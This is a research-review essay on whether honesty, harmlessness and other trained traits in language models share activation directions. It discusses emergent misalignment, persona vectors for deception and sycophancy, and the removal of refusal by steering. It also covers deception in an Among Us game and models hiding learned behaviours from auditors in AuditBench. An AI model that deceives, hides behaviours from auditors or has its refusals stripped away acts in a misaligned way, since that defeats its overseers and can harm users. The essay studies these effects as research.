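If preference training only added a vector to a model's activations, then adding the right vector to the model before that training should lower the preference loss about as much as the training does. Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) tried this in *The Anatomy of Alignment* with the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. They used SimPO, a preference method similar to DPO that needs no reference model and averages log-probabilities over the tokens of a reply.

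| Method | Preference loss on new data |
|---|---|
| No change | 6.99 |
| Best fixed vector | 5.39 |
| Adapter that adjusts its vector to each activation | 2.58 |
| Full fine-tuning | 2.19 |

The best fixed vector achieved a third of the reduction that full fine-tuning did. The adapter achieved 92% of full fine-tuning's reduction at the same layer, so the fixed vector fell short because it could not vary with the text, not because one layer offers too little control.

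Ferrao and colleagues computed the fixed vectors by difference-in-means from preferred and rejected replies instead of training them on the preference loss, so a better fixed vector may exist. They argue that even a trained fixed vector lacks the capacity for such varied data, but they didn't test this.

They also trained linear probes to tell preferred replies from rejected ones. The best probe was right 54.75% of the time, hardly better than guessing. The training set had only 800 examples, so a larger one might give better results. Still, in this dataset it does not seem easy to tell preferred replies from rejected ones along a single direction.

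Small interventions do better on narrower tasks. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Hidden-State Alignment*, kept the model's weights fixed and trained additions to the outputs of a few attention heads and other components. Some additions were constant vectors, and others depended on the current activation. Training between 256 and 16,384 numbers gave results competitive with DPO on writing positive film reviews, summarising posts, and answering from a supplied text that contradicts what the model has learned. In the film review task, the preferred words are similar from one example to the next, so the token differences in *D-STEER* would cluster.

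The same experiments suggest that DPO itself does something more complicated. The researchers set each component's output to zero in turn and measured how the probability of the preferred behaviour changed. Within a single model, some components made the behaviour more likely and others made it less likely. DPO substantially rearranged these effects and could weaken the negative ones, but some negative effects remained after training.

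### One pair of models and 80 preference pairs

Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, also concludes that alignment is low-rank, and that it is concentrated in the middle layers. The evidence comes from 80 pairs of preferred and rejected replies. For each pair, Chaudhury replaced one layer's activations in the base version of Llama 3.2 1B with those from the instruction-tuned version, and measured how much more the base model then favoured the preferred reply.

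The swaps had most of their effect in the middle layers, while replacing activations with random noise had almost no effect. In a LASSO regression predicting the effect from the distance between the two models' activations at each of the 16 layers, only layer 8 had a non-zero coefficient. LASSO sets weak coefficients to zero, and when several layers carry similar information, it often keeps just one. The coefficient was negative (−0.18), so larger differences at layer 8 went with smaller gains, which is odd if alignment takes place there.

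To test whether the change is low rank, Chaudhury reduced the tuned model's activations at layer 9 to their four largest components and copied only those into the base model. This had about as large an effect as copying the complete activations (161.6 and 160.3). But the components came from the tuned model's activations, not from the difference between the two models. A model's activations can have a few dominant directions before any alignment training, so the result could mean only that the activations compress well. Compressing the base model's own activations in the same way would have been a useful control. It is also unclear how much of the activations the four components capture, because the paper's text gives about 15% of the variance and its table gives a ratio of 0.986.

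In the opposite experiment, copying base activations into the tuned model changed little. This is hard to reconcile with a single shift that can be added and removed. The tuned model's later layers may also have changed and compensated for the swap. Chaudhury describes the tuned model as supervised fine-tuned, but one figure labels it a DPO model, so the study may not be about preference training.

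### Directions in the weights

Researchers can also look for a dominant direction in the weights. In *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used LoRA, a training method that freezes the original weights and adds a low-rank matrix to each of them. In their main experiments, each added matrix had rank at most 64. They split each added matrix by singular value into a "head" of the 16 largest components and a "tail" of the rest.

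In a run with Qwen2.5 0.5B, the effective rank fell from 43.6 to 41.5 early in training and ended at 42.0. It would be 64 if all the singular values were equal and 1 if only one were nonzero. This seems to rule out a single dominant direction, but the measure is sensitive to small singular values, so the behavioural tests are more informative. If one singular value were 10 and the other 63 were 0.5, the effective rank would be about 40, even though the largest value would account for 86% of the sum of squares.

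For those tests, Zhang and colleagues used DPO to train two versions of the same base model, one on tasks that favoured quick, direct answers and the other on tasks that favoured working through several steps. Loading only the head of either update into the base model produced most of the visible change in behaviour. Loading only the tail left the model close to the base. When they combined the head from one run with the tail from the other, the result behaved more like the model from the run that supplied the head.

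However, the head alone was not enough for learning. In another experiment, they removed the tail after every training step, so the model could learn only through its 16 largest components. It improved on some tasks but did much worse than with normal training, especially on tasks unlike the training data. Training with only the tail achieved little. A few components can therefore dominate the finished model's behaviour even though others are needed during training.

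Part of this contrast may come from size, because Zhang and colleagues loaded the head and tail at their original strengths, and the tail is smaller by definition. Scaling the tail up to match the head would show whether its directions are unimportant or merely weak. The tasks also had answers that could be checked automatically, so the results may not carry over to honesty or refusal.

Even the head contains 16 components for each weight matrix, and the researchers adapted seven matrices in every layer, so the change is far from a single direction. This doesn't contradict the parallel shifts in *D-STEER*, because a high-rank matrix can move all activations in nearly the same way if its inputs have a large part in common, as (3, 1) and (3, −1) did in the earlier example.

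### Style features and honesty features

Ferrao and colleagues built their adapter to show what preference training changes. It works through a sparse autoencoder, so each adjustment to an activation is a combination of features that researchers have already labelled. A language model sorted these features into groups, including alignment (concepts such as ethics, safety and honesty) and style (formatting and punctuation). Its classifications agreed only moderately with human ones.

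After training, alignment features' share of the active features fell by 44% in Gemma 2 2B and 54% in the 9B model. The share of style features rose by 155% and 256%, respectively. To find out which changes mattered, the researchers switched off the adapter's adjustments to one group of features at a time and measured the preference loss again.

| Adjustments switched off | Loss, 2B model | Loss, 9B model |
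|---|---|---|
| None | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Alignment features | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Style features | 5.12 | 3.21 |

In the 2B model, switching off the style adjustments undid more than half of the improvement from 6.99, while switching off the alignment adjustments made almost no difference. The effect was smaller in the 9B model, but style still mattered more, even though the style group had fewer features (1,889 versus 2,920). When Ferrao and colleagues trained new adapters that could not use style features, TruthfulQA scores rose by 4.0 points in the 2B model and 0.7 in the 9B.

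The adapters badly damaged the models, so they are an imperfect substitute for ordinary preference training. With the adapter, the 9B model's score on school mathematics fell from 76% to zero, and its win rate in a comparison of open-ended replies fell from 35% to 0.2%. A fully fine-tuned version kept its mathematics score. The adapter may have pushed style features to extremes that normal training avoids.

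The result still gives some support to the idea that a large shared shift comes from learning a style. If so, changes to honesty or refusal might be only a small part of the total change. One could test this by fine-tuning the same base model on replies that differ from its own only in style, then comparing the resulting mean shift with the one from DPO. If the two were nearly parallel, removing the shared part would leave the changes more likely to concern honesty and harm.

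## Do honesty, harmlessness and other trained traits share a direction?

The broadest claim is that alignment is a single quantity. If so, vectors for different traits should point in the same direction, steering one trait should shift the others, and damaging one should damage the others.

The strict form of the claim, that honesty and harmlessness never fall as some number $q$ rises, is easy to test. If model A is more honest than model B, then A has the higher $q$, so A must be at least as harmless as B. One clear case of a model that is both more honest and more harmful than another would refute this form. If one trait changes and the other doesn't, the evidence against it is weaker, because the unchanged trait may already be at its maximum.

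### When narrow training spreads

Emergent misalignment is the best evidence for a shared direction. It occurs when a model fine-tuned on bad examples from one narrow area, such as insecure code or harmful medical advice, gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. In 2025, Soligo, Turner and co-authors computed a difference-in-means direction for this behaviour in several such models. Directions from models trained on different data mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8, and changing activations along one of them could cause or reduce the misalignment.

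Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, repeated the comparison with more varied training data. One dataset contained only odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on these tastes also makes models misaligned. The researchers rewrote some of the medical advice and the odd tastes as programming exercises with the same content. The table gives cosines averaged over all layers.

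| Model | Training data of the two versions | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1 32B | medical advice, financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1 32B | medical advice, insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo-3.1 32B | financial advice, insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | medical advice, odd tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | medical advice, the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | medical advice, odd tastes as code | −0.12 |

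Format affected the direction more than content did. Harmful medical advice and harmless but unusual preferences gave nearly the same direction when both were written as conversations, while the same medical advice written as code gave a clearly different one. A shared format may therefore account for much of the high cosine similarities from 2025.

Noise could explain some of the low cosines. The same content produced far fewer misaligned answers as code than as advice (a drop of 52.5% on average), which may have left fewer of them to average when computing a direction. But noise doesn't explain Li and colleagues' ablation results for the Olmo model trained on medical advice. Ablating the model's own direction cut misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%. Ablating a direction that was only noise should have changed little, but ablating the insecure-code model's direction raised misaligned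 answers to 15.28%.

Li and colleagues also found that the damage fades with distance from the training data. For 822 test prompts, they measured how far each one's activation in the original model lay from the average for the training prompts. Nearer prompts drew more harmful replies after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. This result is compatible with a single direction, since by the earlier formula for a gradient step, distant prompts could move the same way but less far. When a system prompt told models to be evil, the correlation ranged from −0.66 to +0.69, so fine-tuning and prompting don't seem to produce the same evil character.

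Other work finds overlap that falls short of a common direction. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compared three fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 3B. Three of the five top-ranked attention heads were the same in every version, and their activations could partly substitute for each other. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports low cosines between misalignment directions from different domains at every layer. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), the activation changes on training prompts could reconstruct the changes on unrelated prompts with a cosine of 0.7 to 0.9. This took 128 components, whereas one would have been enough if training had moved everything along a single direction.

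A vector from narrow training can still have wide effects. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5 27B on insecure code and averaged the resulting change in activations at each layer. When they added these averages to the original model, it gave coherent harmful answers in all 16 categories of two collections of harmful requests. But the original model almost never answered such requests, so a vector that mainly weakened refusal would have had the same effect in all 16. The categories cover different subjects but test only whether the model answers harmful requests, so the result is little evidence about honesty or flattery.

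### The assistant and the angel

Chat models can play many characters, but alignment training makes a helpful assistant the default. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a direction that represents this character in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model answered 240 questions in each of 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, under five different instructions per role. Lu and colleagues averaged the activations over the replies that stayed in role, then subtracted the mean of the role averages from the model's average as its default self:

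$$a = \bar{h}_{\mathrm{assistant}} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{r=1}^{n} \bar{h}_r$$

At the middle layer, this assistant axis had a cosine above 0.71 with the line along which the roles varied most. Reviewers and consultants were at one end of that line, and bards and ghosts at the other. The order of the roles was much the same in all three models (correlations above 0.92). The roles also varied along other directions, and it took 4 to 19 directions to account for 70% of their variation.

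The axis affects harmful behaviour. Lu and colleagues used prompts that told a model to play someone willing to help with harm, which worked 65% to 89% of the time. They then prevented the projection on the axis from falling below a minimum $\tau$, where $v$ is the unit vector along the axis:

$$h' = h - v \cdot \min(h \cdot v - \tau,\; 0)$$

If $\tau$ is 4, a projection of 1 rises to 4 and a projection of 6 stays the same. Applying this minimum in Qwen and Llama cut harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability. Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the minimum using these same measurements, so the reduction may be slightly overstated.

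This is not a direction for good values. Angels and demons were about equally far from the assistant, but the model gave more harmful answers after playing a demon. Across all the roles, position on the axis had a correlation of only 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful answers to a later question. Even that correlation could arise without the axis representing values. Suppose the assistant almost never gives a harmful answer, angels never do and demons always do. With equal numbers of angels and demons, half of the answers far from the assistant are harmful, so distance from the assistant predicts harm even though it is the same for angels and demons.

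The axis also mixes values with manner. In Qwen, "transparent", "grounded" and "flexible" were near the assistant's end, and "enigmatic", "subversive" and "dramatic" were near the other. When Lu and colleagues added the axis from chat models to base models, the base models more often described themselves as therapists or consultants and less often mentioned a religious purpose. Neither change is an increase in honesty or harmlessness. To isolate values, one would have to compare characters who are equally assistant-like, such as an honest consultant and a dishonest one.

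### One honesty vector in four settings

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, built an honesty vector by contrasting honest and dishonest versions of 50 scenarios they wrote. In each scenario, Llama-3.3 70B had made a mistake at its job, such as missing a security hole in a code review, and an affected user asked about it. The two versions differed only in a closing instruction to report the mistake truthfully or to deflect.

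Logistic regression on the replies' activations gave them both a direction $\hat{v}$ and a threshold $m$ between honest and dishonest projections. They left every token above the threshold alone. For a token with a projection $\rho$ below it, one method moves the projection to a target $s$ among the honest values, and the other reflects it across the threshold:

$$h' = h + (s - \rho)\,\hat{v} \qquad \text{or} \qquad h' = h + 2\alpha(m - \rho)\,\hat{v}$$

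With a threshold of 2, a target of 5 and $\alpha = 1$, a projection of 1 becomes 5 under the first method and 3 under the second. Herbster and colleagues then used the vector in situations unlike the original scenarios. One was MASK, a test in which a prompt pushes the model to lie. Another was Among Us, a game in which impostors have to deceive the rest of the crew. In the game, the researchers steered only the impostors.

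| Measure | No steering | Moved to target | Reflected |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASK honesty score | 53.6% | 81.2% | 75.5% |
| Among Us games won by the crew | 49% | 95% | 80% |
| MASK honesty score after harmful fine-tuning | 46.2% | 79.4% | 74.6% |
| Misaligned replies after harmful fine-tuning | 40.7% | 24.2% | 20.8% |

In a fourth setting, AuditBench, an investigator has to uncover a behaviour that a model has learned to hide. The vector raised the success rate to between 80% and 90%, compared with about 40% for an earlier honesty-steering tool. Some of the gain in Among Us may come from worse play, because moving projections to the target also made Llama worse at ordinary tasks. The reflection method harmed Llama's performance on those tasks much less and still raised the crew's win rate to 80%, so worse play probably isn't the main explanation.

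This is good evidence for a general honesty direction, because the same vector worked whether a prompt, a game or fine-tuning had caused the dishonesty. The vector also came from the model before harmful fine-tuning, which fits the earlier finding that truthfulness directions change little in training. But MASK, Among Us and AuditBench all measure forms of honesty, so they don't show that honesty and harmlessness share a direction.

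The last two rows of the table do compare traits, and they are evidence against a single quantity determining both honesty and harmlessness. They come from a version of Llama fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Before that fine-tuning, the model had a MASK score of 56.3% and gave no misaligned replies. With steering, the fine-tuned model was far more honest than the original, but more than a fifth of its replies were misaligned. A model couldn't become both more honest and more harmful if one quantity determined both traits. Steering did reduce misaligned replies by 40% to 50%, so the traits may overlap, or some of those replies may have been harmful because they were dishonest.

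Herbster and colleagues also steered models towards compassion when a prompt told the models to be dismissive. They computed a separate vector for compassion, which worked best at layer 29 of Llama, three layers after the best layer for honesty. Nobody appears to have published the cosine similarity between the honesty and compassion vectors, or between either vector and the assistant axis.

### A vector for every trait

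Chen and co-authors introduced persona vectors in 2025, with a separate vector for each trait. To find one, a model answers questions under instructions to show a trait, such as sycophancy, and again under instructions to suppress it. The vector is the difference between the model's mean activations for the two sets of replies. As Lambert explains, the method needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. It therefore produces a vector for anything one can describe, so separate vectors don't show that the traits are separate.

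The angles between vectors are more informative, but published comparisons mostly concern personality. *PERSONA* (2026) compares ten vectors, one for each end of five personality dimensions. Opposite ends have strongly negative cosines, and some traits from different dimensions, such as nervous and careless, have positive ones. In preliminary work on models of up to 3 billion parameters, *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (2025) found that the sycophancy vector was most similar to the extraversion vector. It was also notably similar to the vector for "honesty-humility", perhaps because modesty encourages agreement. If honesty and resistance to flattery shared a single direction, the honesty vector should point away from the sycophancy vector.

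Vectors for two bad traits can also resemble each other for reasons unrelated to values. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compared persona vectors with features from a learned dictionary. No feature had a cosine similarity above 0.38 with any of the vectors. The evil vector resembled features for violence and manipulation, among others, but both it and the hallucination vector resembled a feature for elaborate, dramatic prose. A shared dramatic style could therefore make evil and hallucination look like a common kind of misalignment.

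A low cosine between two vectors doesn't prove that they control different things. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) steered models with vectors for critical roles, such as a sceptic or a judge. The selected vectors had low cosines with a vector made specifically for sycophancy, but they reduced sycophancy 68% as much as that vector did in a Gemma model and 98% as much in a Qwen model. Similarly, quite different refusal vectors can act through the same circuit.

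In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) covered far more behaviours, computing 50 vectors for Llama 3.1 8B. Steering averaged 90.8 out of 100 for personality traits and 71.3 for misaligned behaviours such as deception, slightly better than prompting the same model. For imitations of public figures, steering scored 51.4 and prompting 89.1. The average coherence of replies was also lower with steering, at 49.3 compared with about 88 with prompting.

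Such differences are only weak evidence against a single quantity, because two traits could depend on different amounts of the same quantity. Bas and Novak also report that the separation between positive and negative examples didn't predict success (correlation −0.045), whereas Braun found that it did. Bas and Novak describe their measure in one place as a gap in activations and in another as a gap in trait scores, so they and Braun may have measured different things. The cosines between Bas and Novak's 50 vectors would be better evidence of whether the behaviours share a direction.

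### One quantity on a curve

A single number can describe a trait even when no single direction increases it everywhere. Suppose activations lie on a circle around the origin and a trait grows as they move anticlockwise. Position on the circle describes the trait completely, but the direction that increases it is (0, 1) at the point (1, 0) and (−1, 0) at the point (0, 1). These directions are perpendicular, so a vector that increases the trait in one region can fail to do so in another.

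Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) developed a method for such cases in *Curveball Steering*. They transform activations with a polynomial function, take a step along the difference between two group averages in the transformed space, and convert the result back to an activation. A straight step in the transformed space follows a curve in the original one. The method worked better than linear steering for several behaviours and emotional tones in Llama-3.2 1B and Phi-3.5 mini.

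Their direct evidence that activation space is curved is less convincing. They trained autoencoders, networks that compress activations and then restore them, and compared the shortest path between two activations along the surface the autoencoder had learned with a straight line between them. A ratio of path length to line length of 1 was supposed to mean that the space is flat. But they measured the line in the compressed coordinates and the path in the original ones. If restoring activations tripled every distance, a flat surface would have a ratio of 3.

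The better steering results suggest that a single straight direction is too simple for some traits. Raval and colleagues fitted each behaviour separately, so the results don't suggest that the traits share a curve. The ratios also differed between behaviours, such as seeking power and accepting correction.

### Steering one trait and measuring the rest

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, measured side effects more systematically than anyone else. They removed refusal, or reduced hallucination or bias, in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, using five steering methods. Then they tested everything else, including flattery, moral judgement, political views and reasoning, on 18 datasets in all. If $y_d$ is the score on dataset $d$ before steering and $y_d'$ the score afterwards, their measure of side effects over $n$ datasets is:

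$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d}(y_d' - y_d)^2}$$

Side effects were largest for social behaviours, such as flattery and encouraging users to keep chatting, and for moral and political judgements. For these, the measure exceeded 10% in Llama and was around 5% in the other two models. Reasoning scores changed by less than 2%. Traits are therefore not independent. If a single quantity controlled them, they would improve together. The measure cannot test this because it squares each change, so it gives the same result whether two traits improve together or one improves at the other's expense.

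Some individual results fit a single shared quantity, and others don't. The most consistent effects of removing refusal were that models became more sycophantic and more inclined to prolong conversations, as we would expect if one quantity controlled these traits. Removing refusal also severely damaged Llama's moral judgement and increased its agreement with toxic statements, but had negligible effects on both in Qwen. In some settings, reducing one kind of bias in Qwen increased another, so even "bias" did not behave as one quantity. Steering against hallucination moved Gemma's political views to the left and Llama's to the right.

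Siu and colleagues suggest that the side effects of steering may not come from a common trait. Models may represent more features than their activations have dimensions. If so, the features' directions can't all be perpendicular, and steering along one would slightly shift others, even unrelated ones. This would explain why the side effects differ so much between models, but they present it only as a hypothesis. General damage from steering could also contribute, and steering with equally disruptive random vectors would show how much.

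### Training that moves one trait at a time

In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) computed vectors for evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous behaviour at 17 points in the pretraining of OLMo-3 7B. The first usable vectors appeared after 0.22% of pretraining. The evil vector reached its full effect early, while the humour vector had barely any effect by the end. On a two-dimensional map of the vectors, the four traits were distinct from the start. Evil and impoliteness moved in parallel, so the two may be related.

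Moskvoretskii and colleagues then added the pretraining vectors to the model after each stage of alignment training. Supervised fine-tuning weakened only the impolite vector's effect, and DPO later weakened the effects of the evil and sycophantic vectors. If both stages had moved the model along a shared direction, all three effects should have weakened together. However, the experiment measures how strongly a vector can push the model towards a trait, not how often the model shows that trait on its own.

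Developers also find that good behaviour spreads less easily than it would if it depended on a single quantity. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's attempts to shape the character of its Claude models often change their behaviour only in narrow contexts. The post reports one company's experience and includes no measurements of directions. In emergent misalignment, by contrast, training on a few thousand examples of bad code can make a model behave worse in many contexts. Both findings could fit a single general quantity if Claude is already close to its maximum, but then Claude's remaining faults would have to come from something else.
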